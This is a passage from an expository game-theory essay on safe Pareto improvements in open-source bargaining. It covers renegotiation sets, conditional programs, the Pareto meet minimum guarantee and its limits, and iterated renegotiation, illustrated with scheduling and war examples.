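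Players can also accept lotteries. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players can choose from a continuous range of actions, and note that shared randomisation makes this assumption nearly harmless. A renegotiation set can then be a region of payoffs. Suppose player 1 accepts any improvement that gives player 2 at most 1.2, and player 2 accepts any that gives player 1 at most 1.6. The best outcome in the agreement set for both players is (1.6, 1.2). They can reach it with a lottery that chooses slot 1 with probability 0.3, slot 2 with probability 0.1 and slot 3 with probability 0.6. Neither player needs to guess the other's limit, whereas under Algorithm 1 both would have had to name exactly these payoffs.

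Renegotiation sets make agreement easier but don't guarantee it. If player 1 accepts only slot 1 and player 2 accepts only slot 2, the agreement set is empty and the payoffs stay at (0, 0). Whether players would choose overlapping sets depends on which outcomes they can safely add, which involves the Pareto meet minimum, each player's lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes.

### When adding an outcome backfires

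Adding an acceptable outcome to a player's renegotiation set can leave that player worse off, even though the other player has to accept the outcome too, because the selection function may pick it in place of a better one. DiGiovanni and colleagues show this with two possible renegotiation sets for player 2 in the Scheduling Game. Player 1 gains from adding (1, 1) to its own set if player 2 has one of these sets, and may lose if player 2 has the other.

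To put numbers on this, consider a partial concession by player 2. Player 1 goes to slot 1, and player 2 joins with probability 0.7 and otherwise goes to slot 2. The expected payoffs are (2.1, 0.7). Player 2 might prefer this to always giving way because it makes demanding slot 1 less profitable. Suppose player 1 accepts slot 1 and the partial concession, but not slot 3. Player 1 faces one of two opponents:

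- A firm opponent accepts only slots 2 and 3.
- A flexible opponent accepts slots 2 and 3 and the partial concession.

Suppose also that the selection function picks the efficient outcome that is best for player 2. The players' defaults are still "always slot 1" and "always slot 2".

| Player 1 accepts | Firm opponent | Flexible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 and the partial concession | 0, 0 | 2.1, 0.7 |
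| The same, plus slot 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| The same, plus slot 3 only against the firm opponent | 1, 1 | 2.1, 0.7 |

If player 1 adds slot 3 against everyone, the firm opponent now agrees to meet, and player 1 gains 1. But against the flexible opponent, the agreement set now contains both the partial concession and slot 3. Neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, so the selection function may pick either. This one picks slot 3, and player 1 loses 1.1.

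If player 1 thinks the opponent is flexible with probability 0.6, the original set is worth 0.6 × 2.1 = 1.26. Adding slot 3 against everyone lowers this to 1, so player 1 would rather leave it out and risk no meeting. Adding it only against a firm opponent raises the value to 1.66.

To achieve this, Player 1 has to make the set depend on which outcomes the other player accepts. The default outcome alone isn't enough, because it is the same against both opponents.

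### Sets that depend on the other player

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each player's set depend on the other player's program. A set-valued renegotiation function for player 1, written RN₁, takes two inputs, player 2's set-valued renegotiation function RN₂ and the default outcome a. It returns player 1's renegotiation set, RN₁(RN₂, a). For every possible RN₂, the function has to meet two conditions:

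- for every outcome a, each outcome in RN₁(RN₂, a) gives both players at least as much as a does; and
- for at least one outcome a, the set contains an outcome that gives at least one player strictly more.

The sets also have to be closed, meaning that they include their boundaries. Otherwise the selection function might have nothing to pick. For example, if player 2 accepted only improvements that give player 1 strictly less than 1, the agreement set could contain outcomes worth 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on to player 1, and there would always be a better one.

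Taken literally, the condition requiring a strict improvement excludes a function that never accepts anything. But DiGiovanni and colleagues later use such a function to represent a player who doesn't renegotiate, and *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* does the same. Allowing it causes no problems, because the players return to their defaults when the set is empty.

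In the example with the firm and flexible opponents, player 1 can use a function that, after a mismatch, accepts slot 1 and the partial concession, and also accepts slot 3 if RN₂ accepts neither of them. This function returns all three outcomes against the firm opponent and leaves out slot 3 against the flexible one, which produces the last row of the table.

The repair works if player 2's set stays as it was. But a flexible opponent who knew player 1's function could refuse the partial concession, trigger the offer of slot 3, and get 1 instead of 0.7. Whether fallback offers encourage opponents to be firmer is a serious question for the whole approach. It is separate from the technical point that using the same set against every opponent can force player 1 to give up a good outcome against one to reach agreement with another.

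In this example, player 2's function returns the same set whatever player 1 does. If each function depends on the other, the players also need assurance that the calculation ends, and we assume here that it does.

### Algorithm 2, line by line

The resulting program, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call a conditional set-valued renegotiation (CSR) program, again contains a default program, d₁ or d₂. In place of a function that names one outcome, it contains a set-valued renegotiation function. The selection function, written sel, is the same for both players. From player 1's side, Algorithm 2 is:

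```
Input: player 2's program p₂
1  if p₂ is a CSR program (with some d₂ and RN₂):
2      â ← (d₁(d₂), d₂(d₁))
3      I ← RN₁(RN₂, â) ∩ RN₂(RN₁, â)
4      if I is not empty:
5          â ← sel(I)
6      return player 1's action in â
7  else:
8      return d₁(p₂)
```

Lines 1, 2 and 8 work as in Algorithm 1. Line 3 computes both renegotiation sets for the default outcome and takes their intersection I, which is the agreement set. If I is not empty, line 5 replaces the default outcome with the selected one. Line 6 then returns player 1's part of the outcome stored in â.

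Here is how the program runs against the firm and flexible opponents, with the function for player 1 described above and the selection function that favours player 2:

| Step | Firm opponent | Flexible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Default outcome (line 2) | Mismatch, worth 0, 0 | Mismatch, worth 0, 0 |
| Player 1's set (line 3) | Slot 1, partial concession, slot 3 | Slot 1, partial concession |
| Player 2's set (line 3) | Slots 2 and 3 | Slots 2 and 3, partial concession |
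| Agreement set (line 3) | Slot 3 | Partial concession |
| Selected outcome (line 5) | Slot 3 | Partial concession |
| Player 1's action (line 6) | Slot 3 | Slot 1 |

Player 2's program makes the same calculation and returns player 2's part of the same outcome. Against the firm opponent, both players go to slot 3. In the partial concession, player 1 goes to slot 1, and player 2 goes to slot 1 with probability 0.7 and slot 2 with probability 0.3. The players don't have to exchange messages after submitting their programs, because each program can work out both sets.

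Algorithm 1 is close to the special case in which both players always return sets with a single outcome, so that the intersection is non-empty only when they name the same outcome.

DiGiovanni and colleagues informally describe the procedure as renegotiating only if the default outcome is inefficient. Algorithm 2 doesn't test for inefficiency. The test is unnecessary because an efficient default leaves no room for improvement, so the payoffs stay the same.

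If both players adopt CSR programs, neither does worse than if both had used their defaults. Every outcome in the agreement set is at least as good for both players as the default outcome, so the selection function's choice among them doesn't affect safety, though it may greatly affect how the players divide the gains.

### Agreeing on a selection function

If both players accept all three slots, the agreement set contains two efficient outcomes, slot 1 and slot 2. A selection function that favours player 1 picks slot 1, and one that favours player 2 picks slot 2. The players also have to use the same function. If player 1's program selected slot 1 while player 2's selected slot 2, each program would carry out its half of a different outcome, and the players would fail to coordinate again. So it seems the players now have to bargain over the selection function.

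DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing a selection function is a pure coordination problem, in which the players need to make the same choice but don't care which one. They liken it to choosing a programming language for programs that compare each other's text. Two players can fail to coordinate on a language, but neither has a reason to hold out for a particular one.

Their argument starts with any pair of set-valued renegotiation functions and any selection function that together lead from a default outcome to outcome x. It then replaces both players' functions with ones that return only x for that default outcome. The new agreement set contains only x, so every selection function has to pick x. Any outcome the players can reach under one selection function is therefore reachable under every other.

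Conditional sets sometimes let one player make such a translation alone. Suppose the selection function favours player 1, and player 2 would prefer the one that favours player 2. Player 2 can refuse slot 1 against opponents who accept slot 2, and accept all three slots against everyone else. The players then meet in slot 2 if the opponent accepts every slot, and in slot 1 if the opponent accepts only slot 1. These are the same outcomes as under player 2's preferred function.

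But the general translation replaces both players' functions at once, and the replacements depend on what both players would have submitted. It establishes that every outcome is reachable, not that the players will reach the same outcomes as before. To get from reachability to indifference, DiGiovanni and colleagues imagine a variant of the program game:

1. Each player submits a meta-program that specifies a CSR program for every possible selection function, always with the same default.
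2. At the same time, one player, chosen arbitrarily, proposes a selection function.
3. The other players report a selection function in turn.
4. If all the reports match the proposal, the players run the corresponding CSR programs. Otherwise they run their defaults.

A player who dislikes the proposed function can compensate in the meta-program by accepting fewer of the outcomes that the function would favour. Players can do this for every function, so the authors think it reasonable to assume that players expect the same distribution of outcomes whichever function they agree on. A player who expects this has no reason to reject the proposal.

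That assumption is an extra premise about beliefs. The essay on open-source bargaining states it more explicitly: players expect their opponents to bargain equally hard under every selection function. In the formal version, if player 1 thinks there is a 30% chance that player 2 will allow a meeting in slot 1 under one selection function, player 1 must assign the same 30% under any other. The essay's defense is that an opponent who does badly under some function can choose sets that prevent the function from picking a bad outcome.

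Neither source derives the premise from the earlier assumptions, and without it players can easily prefer one selection function to another. Suppose player 1 expects both players to accept all three slots whichever function is used. Player 1 then expects 3 from a function that favours player 1 and 1 from a function that favours player 2, and will hold out for the function that gives 3.

Player 1 could also expect that whichever player a function disfavours will overreact and refuse the other's best slot, while the favoured player accepts every slot. Under the function that favours player 1, player 2 then accepts only slots 2 and 3, and they meet in slot 2. Under the function that favours player 2, player 1 accepts only slots 1 and 3, and they meet in slot 1. Player 1 would therefore want the function that favours player 2.

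Both beliefs are consistent with a subjective equilibrium, which allows players to be wrong about each other. The premise excludes them by assuming that opponents adjust by exactly the right amount. That assumption may be plausible for players who understand the translation argument and expect their opponents to understand it too, but if it fails, the players end up bargaining over the selection function.

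Even if the premise holds, the players must still use the same function. This is easy in the variant with meta-programs, because the others hear the first proposal before they report. Players who submit ordinary CSR programs simultaneously need a convention or prior contact to agree on a function.

### Transitive selection functions

A selection function that always picks an efficient outcome from the agreement set can still penalise a player for accepting more outcomes. One example is the function that picks the efficient outcome with the smallest difference between the players' payoffs, which sounds fair and which many people might propose.

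Suppose the agreement set contains slot 3 and a partial concession by player 1. In the concession, player 2 goes to slot 2, while player 1 goes to slot 2 with probability 0.5 and to slot 1 otherwise. The expected payoffs are (0.5, 1.5). Both outcomes are efficient within the set. The function picks slot 3, where the payoffs are equal.

Now suppose player 2 also accepts slot 1, and player 1 considers adding it. Slot 1 is player 1's favourite, and player 2 likes it just as much as slot 3. But it is a Pareto improvement on slot 3, so slot 3 is no longer efficient within the agreement set. This leaves two candidates:

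| Outcome | Payoffs | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3, 1 | 2 |
| Partial concession by player 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1 |

The function picks the concession, and player 1's payoff falls from 1 to 0.5. Player 1 is worse off because it agreed to an outcome that is better for itself and no worse for player 2.

DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by requiring the selection function to be transitive. Let S be any agreement set, and let S′ be any set of outcomes the players might add to it, each of which gives both players at least as much as sel(S). The function is transitive if sel(S ∪ S′) also gives both players at least as much as sel(S). The function in the example is not transitive, because slot 1 gives both players at least as much as slot 3, but adding slot 1 makes the selected outcome worse for player 1. The essay on open-source bargaining explains that the requirement matters in practice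 because a player whom a larger set could hurt in this way has an incentive not to enlarge it.

An easy way to construct a transitive function is to rank all outcomes in a fixed order that puts every Pareto improvement above the outcome it improves on, and always pick the highest-ranked outcome available. If the players then add outcomes that are at least as good for both as the one previously selected, the new choice is either one of those or the same as before. Ranking outcomes by the sum of the payoffs, with ties going to the outcome that player 1 prefers, gives a transitive function. In the example, this function picks slot 3 at first and slot 1 once both players accept slot 1. Ranking outcomes by player 2's payoff alone, with player 1's payoff breaking ties, also works, so transitivity doesn't limit how much a function can favor one player.

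Transitivity doesn't remove the need for conditional sets. The function that favoured player 2 in the example with the firm and flexible opponents was transitive, but it still replaced (2.1, 0.7) with (1, 1) when player 1 added slot 3. The definition doesn't rule this out, because slot 3 is worse for player 1 than the outcome it replaced.

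## The payoff that willing renegotiators can guarantee

Renegotiation sets don't help players who accept only their own favourite outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, each player can add further outcomes to their set without risk, and that these additions make the sets overlap. The overlap guarantees each player a minimum payoff, whatever default programs the players started with and whichever improvement each hoped for.

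### The Pareto meet minimum

Let E be the set of efficient outcomes of the base game. The Pareto meet minimum (PMM) is the pair of payoffs

uᴾᴹᴹ = (min u₁(a) over all a in E, min u₂(a) over all a in E).

Each player's entry is their payoff in the efficient outcome they like least. The Pareto meet is the set of outcomes that give every player at least this much. DiGiovanni and colleagues take the term from Rabin's *A Model of Pre-Game Communication* (1994).

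If the players of the Scheduling Game can use shared lotteries, their possible payoffs fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3). The efficient outcomes lie on the edge between slot 1 and slot 2, where the two payoffs add up to 4. Each player's lowest payoff on this edge is 1, which player 1 gets in slot 2 and player 2 gets in slot 1. The PMM is therefore (1, 1), which is inefficient because a fair coin toss between the two slots gives expected payoffs of (2, 2).

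Slot 3 gives exactly (1, 1), but the PMM would be the same if slot 3 didn't exist. The players could then get their PMM payoffs in expectation from a lottery that picks slot 1 with probability 1/4, slot 2 with probability 1/4 and a mismatch, in which they don't meet, with probability 1/2.

### Bargaining as before, with less to lose

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* introduces the idea with the Costly War game. Aliceland and Bobbesia have to divide a territory worth 100 units. They can agree on any split, but if they don't agree, they fight a war that costs each of them 50 units in expectation. We take this to be the net result of fighting, so the payoffs from war are (−50, −50). The efficient outcomes are the splits of the whole territory, from (100, 0) to (0, 100), and the PMM is (0, 0).

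Each country commits to a bargaining strategy without seeing the other's. As in the Scheduling Game, if each holds the same belief about the other, both may demand everything and go to war.

Now suppose that each country can commit to replacing war with some better outcome, provided the other country names the same replacement. Both name an outcome worth (0, 0), such as leaving the territory empty. They also commit to bargain exactly as they would if failure still meant war. The replacement makes no difference if they reach an agreement, but if they don't, each gets 0 instead of −50. Both Aliceland and Bobbesia keep their chance of winning the whole territory.

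A replacement worth more to Bobbesia could take away Aliceland's chance of winning its full demand. If failure gave Bobbesia 20, it would prefer failure to giving up the territory, so it would have a good reason to resist that demand. At (0, 0), Bobbesia gets the same from failure as from conceding everything. The essay describes the PMM as the best point from which each player can still move to their own favourite outcome without making the other worse off.

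Bobbesia used to lose 50 by refusing Aliceland's demand and now loses nothing, so its bargaining position has still changed. The argument relies on the commitment to bargain as before, though the essay shows how to weaken this requirement a little. Aliceland can make its agreement to the replacement conditional on Bobbesia bargaining as before. Aliceland then has to believe that, if Bobbesia doesn't, Bobbesia will bargain as it would have if Aliceland had proposed no replacement.

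In this version of the game, the countries have agreed in advance to allow replacements and have to name the same one. The construction with renegotiation sets doesn't require the advance agreement or the matching choice.

### The Pareto meet projection

Which outcomes can a player safely add to a renegotiation set? DiGiovanni and colleagues' answer is the player's Pareto meet projection (PMP). For player 1 and an outcome a, it consists of every outcome b that satisfies

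- u₁(b) ≥ max{u₁ᴾᴹᴹ, u₁(a)}, and
- u₂(b) = max{u₂ᴾᴹᴹ, u₂(a)}.

A player's projection raises the other player's payoff to that other player's PMM payoff if it is below it, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The player's own payoff can be anything at least as high as both their own PMM payoff and their payoff at a.

In a diagram with player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis, player 1's projection is a horizontal line and player 2's is a vertical one. Here are three examples from the Scheduling Game:

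| Starting outcome | Player 1's projection | Player 2's projection | Meeting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1, 1) to (3, 1) | (1, 1) to (1, 3) | 1, 1 |
| 1.5, 0.75 | (1.5, 1) to (3, 1) | (1.5, 1) to (1.5, 2.5) | 1.5, 1 |
| 1.2, 1.2 | (1.2, 1.2) to (2.8, 1.2) | (1.2, 1.2) to (1.2, 2.8) | 1.2, 1.2 |

The players can get (1.5, 0.75) from a lottery that picks slot 1 with probability 3/8, slot 3 with probability 3/8, and a mismatch otherwise. Player 1 already gets more than their PMM payoff there, so the meeting point raises only player 2's payoff. At (1.2, 1.2), both players get more than their PMM payoffs, so the projections meet at the starting outcome. In general, the meeting point gives each player the larger of their payoff at the starting outcome and their PMM payoff.

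The projections may not overlap if the players have only a few separate outcomes to choose from. Without slot 3 and the lotteries, only slot 1, slot 2 and the mismatches remain. From a mismatch, player 1's projection then contains only slot 1, and player 2's contains only slot 2. With lotteries, both projections again contain an outcome worth (1, 1). This is why DiGiovanni and colleagues assume a continuous range of actions.

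### Extending a renegotiation set

Suppose player 1 uses a program of the kind described by Algorithm 2, with a default program and a conditional renegotiation set. The original outcome is the outcome this program leads to against a given opponent, possibly after renegotiation. The PMP-extension of player 1's program is the same, except that against each opponent the renegotiation set also includes player 1's projection from the original outcome.

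The projection starts from the original outcome, not the default outcome, so it depends on the opponent. This matters in the earlier example, where the partial concession is worth (2.1, 0.7). Player 1 accepts slot 1 and the partial concession. The firm opponent accepts slots 2 and 3, and the flexible opponent accepts the partial concession as well.

| | Firm opponent | Flexible opponent |
|---|---|---|
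| Neither player extends | 0, 0 | 2.1, 0.7 |
| Only player 1 extends | 1, 1 | 2.1, 0.7 |
| Both players extend | 1, 1 | 2.1, 1 |

Against the firm opponent, the original outcome is (0, 0), so the extension adds every outcome from (1, 1) to (3, 1). One of these is slot 3, which the firm opponent accepts. Against the flexible opponent, the original outcome is (2.1, 0.7), so the extension adds only the outcomes from (2.1, 1) to (3, 1). Slot 3 is not among them, so player 1 doesn't risk replacing 2.1 with 1. Earlier, player 1 needed a special rule to offer slot 3 only to the firm opponent, but the extension does this automatically.

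If the flexible opponent also extends its set, it adds the outcomes from (2.1, 1) to (2.1, 1.9). Both sets then contain (2.1, 1), which leaves player 1's payoff unchanged and raises player 2's from 0.7 to 1.

### Theorem 3 and its premises

Theorem 3 of DiGiovanni and colleagues starts from any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than their PMM payoff. It states that if every player replaces their program with its PMP-extension, the new programs form a subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs, and every player gets at least their PMM payoff. The theorem has four premises:

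- *Continuous actions.* Every projection contains at least one outcome.
- *A transitive selection function.* If the players add outcomes that are at least as good for both as the one selected before, the new selection is also at least as good for both.
- *Players are certain that CSR won't be punished.* This is Assumption 8(i), which applies Assumption 4 to Algorithm 2. Under the same conditions as before, a program that never renegotiates responds to a CSR program as it would to that program's default.
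- *Players are certain that PMP-extension won't be punished.* This is Assumption 8(ii). Suppose player 1 extends, and consider any CSR program that player 1 thinks player 2 might submit. Player 2's renegotiation set stays the same, or it gains outcomes from player 1's projection. It loses nothing.

If RN₁⁺ is player 1's extended renegotiation function, Assumption 8(ii) requires that for every default outcome a,

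RN₂(RN₁⁺, a) = RN₂(RN₁, a) ∪ V,

where V is some part, possibly empty, of player 1's projection from the original outcome.

The paper's defence of this is that player 2 has nothing to gain from a hostile response. Every outcome that player 1 adds is at least as good for both players as the original one, and none gives player 2 more at player 1's expense. This defence takes the original outcome as given, but player 2 might try to change it by accepting less in the first place. Assumption 8(ii) excludes opponents who do that.

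The theorem shows that extending is as good as not extending. To turn that result into a prediction, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that players include more outcomes in their sets whenever this leaves their expected payoff unchanged.

### Why adding the projection doesn't hurt

The proof first uses Assumption 8(i) to treat every program as a CSR program. A program that never renegotiates behaves just like a CSR program whose default is that program and which always returns an empty renegotiation set, by the argument in the proof of Proposition 2.

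Now fix any program that player 1 thinks player 2 might submit, and compare player 1's original program with its extension. By Assumption 8(ii), the agreement set keeps every outcome it had, and anything new in it comes from player 1's projection. This leaves three cases:

- If the agreement set gains nothing, the outcome stays the same.
- If the players originally failed to agree and now share some outcomes from the projection, the selection function picks one of those. All of them are at least as good for both players as the original outcome.
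- If the players had already agreed, the selection function chooses from a larger set. The added outcomes are at least as good for both players as the one it picked before, so by transitivity the new choice is too.

Player 1 therefore does at least as well against every program player 1 considers possible, and hence at least as well in expectation. Since the original program was optimal, the extended program is too. The same argument applies to player 2, so the extended programs are also in subjective equilibrium.

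### Why the extended sets overlap

Suppose both players extend and project from the same original outcome. Their sets then share the point where the two projections meet, so the agreement set isn't empty. If either player was below their PMM payoff, this point is a Pareto improvement on the original outcome, so the selection function can no longer pick the original. By transitivity, it must pick something at least as good for both players, which must be one of the added outcomes. All of these give both players at least their PMM payoffs.

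DiGiovanni and colleagues' proof assumes that each player's extended set contains the projection from the outcome that the extended programs reach together. Their definition doesn't quite ensure this. Player 1 projects from the outcome that player 1's unextended program would reach against player 2's submitted program, which is extended. Player 2 projects from the outcome that player 2's unextended program would reach against player 1's extended program, so the two projections can start from different outcomes.

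In an extreme case, suppose the defaults are "always slot 1" and "always slot 2", and after a mismatch each player accepts only the other's favourite slot. Player 1 might do this if certain that player 2 will accept only slot 2, and player 2 might have the corresponding belief about player 1 and slot 1. Player 1 then accepts only slot 2 and player 2 accepts only slot 1, so they get (0, 0).

If only player 2 extends, player 2's set gains the outcomes from (1, 1) to (1, 3), which include slot 2, so the two players' sets overlap there. So when both extend, player 1 projects from (1, 3). That projection contains only slot 2's payoffs, which player 1 already accepted. Similarly, player 2 projects from (3, 1) and adds nothing new. The sets still don't overlap, so the payoffs stay at (0, 0). This happens even though Assumption 8 holds, since neither player's set depends on the other's.

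The premise about larger sets rules out this example, because a player who is certain that the opponent accepts only slot 2 loses nothing by also accepting slots 1 and 3. Alternatively, two extended programs could project from the outcome that their unextended versions would have reached against each other. Both projections would then start from (0, 0) and contain (1, 1). The theorem as stated needs a repair like these, though the problem seems to lie in how the extension is defined rather than in the idea behind it.

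Proposition 4 expresses the guarantee as an SPI. Take any default programs, and build CSR programs around them whose renegotiation sets include the projections. Then each player gets at least

max{payoff from the defaults, PMM payoff}.

DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a partial solution to the SPI selection problem. The players don't have to name the same improvement, and they can still disagree about slots 1 and 2, but their disagreement can no longer leave either of them with a payoff below 1.

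### Why not accept more?

Accepting more outcomes can hurt player 1. Suppose player 1 also accepts the fair coin, worth (2, 2), which both players prefer to (1, 1). Player 2 would then have a reason to refuse slot 1.

Suppose the defaults clash and player 1 accepts only the projection from (0, 0). Every outcome on that line gives player 2 a payoff of 1, so player 2 can't gain by being selective and may as well accept slot 1. The selection function then picks slot 1, because it is better for player 1 than anything else on the line and no worse for player 2. If player 1 also accepts the fair coin toss, player 2 can refuse everything worth more than 2 to player 1. The coin toss is then the best remaining outcome for both, so player 2's payoff rises from 1 to 2 and player 1's falls from 3 to 2.

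Player 1 can't reasonably be certain that player 2 won't respond like this, so the defence of Assumption 8(ii) no longer works. Player 1 could lose even if player 2 didn't respond, because with both slot 1 and the coin toss in the agreement set, a selection function that favours player 2 would pick the coin toss.

Some players will accept the fair coin anyway. Suppose player 1 faces one of two opponents:

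- An opportunist accepts slot 1 if nothing better is on offer, but holds out for the coin toss if player 1 accepts it.
- A stubborn opponent accepts outcomes worth at least 2 to player 2, and otherwise only the projection.

Accepting only the projection gives player 1 a payoff of 3 against the opportunist and 1 against the stubborn opponent. Accepting the coin toss as well gives 2 against either. Player 1 therefore gains from accepting the coin toss only if the stubborn opponent is more likely than the opportunist. So whether players go beyond the projection depends on the details of their beliefs, and for some beliefs that satisfy the assumptions, they do no better than the PMM.

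### Why not accept less?

A different objection is that the argument also justifies adding slot 1 alone. Slot 1 is part of player 1's projection from (0, 0), so player 1 would be just as safe adding only that. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a self-favoring extension. If both players make only self-favoring extensions, they are back at (0, 0).

The authors reply that a self-favoring extension doesn't remove the incentive to add the rest of the projection. Player 1 can take the program that accepts only slot 1 and extend it by the whole projection, and by Theorem 3 the result is again at least as good. Even a player who insists on keeping the self-favoring extension outermost has the same incentive to use a PMP-extension in the default program inside it.

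If the larger set is only "at least as good", a player could still choose either set, so the argument relies on the premise that players prefer the larger one when expected payoffs are equal. This premise often isn't needed. In the earlier example with a 20% chance that player 2 accepts slot 1, accepting slot 3 as well raised player 1's expected payoff from 0.6 to 1.4. The two sets are tied only if player 1 is sure that every opponent either accepts slot 1 or rejects all the other outcomes on the line.

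The guarantee would hold if each player added only the outcome in their projection that is worst for them. Starting from (0, 0), that outcome is (1, 1) for both players. The essay on open-source bargaining justifies adding the whole projection on the grounds that a player willing to accept this worst outcome would presumably also accept outcomes they prefer.

### What the guarantee is worth

How much the players gain depends on how bad their defaults are compared with complete surrender. The table compares several situations, including the earlier war over a territory worth 100, in which country A wins with probability 0.6 and fighting costs each side 20.

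| Situation | Payoffs without renegotiation | PMM | Guaranteed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game, mismatch | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Costly War | −50, −50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| War with costs of 20 | 40, 20 | 0, 0 | 40, 20 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Costly War, each country would rather hand over the whole territory than fight, and the guarantee spares both a loss of 50. The essay also discusses mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, they avoid annihilation under the theorem's assumptions, even if they never agree on anything else.

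In the war with costs of 20, both countries would rather fight than surrender the territory. Both are already above the PMM, so their projections meet at the payoffs of the war, and the theorem guarantees them no improvement over fighting. To replace the war with a lottery, they would have to agree on one by other means. The guarantee helps a country only if fighting costs it more than it expects to win. With costs of 50, the war would be worth (10, −10), and the guarantee would raise only country B's payoff, from −10 to 0.

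Players gain nothing from this guarantee in the Prisoner's Dilemma either. It is efficient for one player to defect while the other cooperates, which gives the defector 3 and the cooperator 0. Since either player could be the cooperator, the PMM is (0, 0), and mutual defection is already better for both.

The PMM depends on the worst efficient outcome for each player, so it is also sensitive to outcomes that nobody expects. If the Scheduling Game had a fourth slot in which a meeting was worth (3.5, 0), that outcome would be efficient, because no other outcome gives player 1 as much. The PMM would then fall from (1, 1) to (1, 0), and player 2 would be guaranteed no more than a mismatch would bring, even if player 1 never demanded slot 4.

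Players who only reach the PMM may also leave a lot of value unused. In the Costly War, they avoid the damage of fighting, but neither country gets any of the 100 disputed units.

### Earlier results about the same minimum

Rabin had derived a similar minimum from a model in which two players talk before they play. In every equilibrium of his model, if the players talk for long enough, each player gets at least as much as in their own least-preferred efficient Nash equilibrium. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient equilibria include slots 1 and 2, so this minimum is also (1, 1). Rabin rejects the stronger hypotheses that communication always leads to a Nash equilibrium and that communication in equilibrium always leads to an efficient one.

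Rabin's result requires the players to know each other's strategies, apart from any randomisation. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, he also considers a weaker concept, negotiated rationalizability, and shows that it doesn't guarantee the PMM. They regard this weaker concept as closer to subjective equilibrium, where players can be wrong about each other. Santos (2000) obtained similar results for players who make announcements in turn instead of simultaneously.

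Theorem 3 therefore guarantees a similar minimum payoff without requiring players to predict each other's strategies correctly. But it requires binding programs that can read each other, whereas Rabin's players only need to talk. Theorem 3 also requires players to be certain that their opponents won't punish an extension.

Yudkowsky came to the PMM by asking how to deal with someone who has a different idea of fairness. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), he considers two agents who know each other's source code and play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The total payoffs are (8, 8) if both always defect and (12, 12) if both always cooperate. An agent who considers (12, 12) fair could refuse every deal that favors the other agent, but this may leave both with (8, 8). Yudkowsky suggests accepting an unfair deal as long as the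 other agent gets less than it would from the deal one considers fair. A deal worth (10, 11) is acceptable because the other agent gets more than half of the total but less than it would have by accepting (12, 12), so it has no incentive to pretend to have a self-serving idea of fairness.

To see the connection with the PMM, suppose each player in the Scheduling Game considers their own favourite slot fair. Player 1 will then accept only outcomes worth less than 1 to player 2, and player 2 will accept only outcomes worth less than 1 to player 1. They can settle just short of (1, 1), or at (1, 1) if each allows the other the full payoff that they consider fair. They do better if their views are less extreme. For example, if player 1 considers (2.5, 1.5) fair and player 2 considers (1.8, 2.2) fair, they can get close to (1.8, 1.5).

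*Cooperative Oracles* later formalised Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. With fair sets, as with renegotiation sets, each player limits what the other can get.

The essay on open-source bargaining credits Yudkowsky with a joint procedure that guarantees the PMM when everyone uses it. He doesn't prove that each player, deciding alone, would choose to use it. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to supply that proof with Assumption 8.

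## Renegotiating over several rounds

Two players who meet in slot 3 of the Scheduling Game avoid a mismatch and get (1, 1), but both would prefer a fair coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which is worth (2, 2). DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiating repeatedly from (1, 1) may not lead to an outcome that leaves no room for improvement, even if every round makes the players strictly better off.

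### Algorithm 3

An iterated version of Algorithm 2 repeats the renegotiation step K times, and each round's result becomes the next round's default outcome. The program contains a default program and a separate set-valued renegotiation function for each round, written RN₁⁽ᵏ⁾ for player 1 in round k. From player 1's side, Algorithm 3 is:

```
Input: player 2's program p₂
1  if p₂ is an iterated program with K rounds:
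2      â ← (d₁(d₂), d₂(d₁))
3      for k = 1, ..., K:
4          I ← RN₁⁽ᵏ⁾(RN₂⁽ᵏ⁾, â) ∩ RN₂⁽ᵏ⁾(RN₁⁽ᵏ⁾, â)
5          if I is not empty:
6              â ← sel(I)
7      return player 1's action in â
8  else:
9      return d₁(p₂)
```

With one round (K = 1), this is Algorithm 2. With more rounds, a player can accept few outcomes at first and more later. If the sets of outcomes the players accept don't overlap in some round, the outcome stays the same and the next round starts from there. The players still submit their programs once and simultaneously, so they can't revise them after seeing the early rounds.

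Each renegotiation set contains only outcomes at least as good for both players as the current one. This keeps the procedure safe but makes concessions permanent. The two payoffs add up to at most 4, so at (1, 1) each player can still get as much as 3. Once player 2's payoff has reached 1.5, no later round can lower it, and player 1 can get at most 2.5. A player holding out for 3 therefore has a reason to keep the other's payoff as close to 1 as possible.

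Requiring a strict gain in every round doesn't prevent this, because the gains can shrink from round to round. If each player gains 0.05 in the first round and half the previous round's gain in each later round, neither gains more than 0.1 in total, however many rounds there are.

### Proposition 5

The formal result applies to games that meet three conditions:

- The game is not zero-sum, so one player's gain isn't always the other's loss.
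- The feasible payoffs form a continuous region that contains the Pareto meet.
- Whenever one player gets their best feasible payoff, every other player gets less than theirs.

The last condition excludes games in which one outcome is best for everyone, where the players have nothing to bargain over. The Scheduling Game with lotteries meets all three conditions. When player 1 gets 3, for example, player 2 gets only 1.

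Proposition 5 states that in any such game, for any number of rounds K and any positive margin, however small, there is a subjective equilibrium with these properties:

- The players' beliefs satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 3, which guaranteed both players their PMM payoffs.
- Every round brings a strict Pareto improvement.
- No player ends up above their PMM payoff by more than the margin.

In this sense the PMM bound is tight: the assumptions behind it don't guarantee the players anything better, even with a thousand rounds.

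### The proof with numbers

In an example with ten rounds and a margin of 0.1, the defaults lead to a mismatch, as before. In round 1, player 1 accepts any improvement that gives both players at least 1 and gives player 2 at most 1.01. The limit on player 2's payoff rises by 0.01 per round, so player 1 is willing to concede 0.1 in total.

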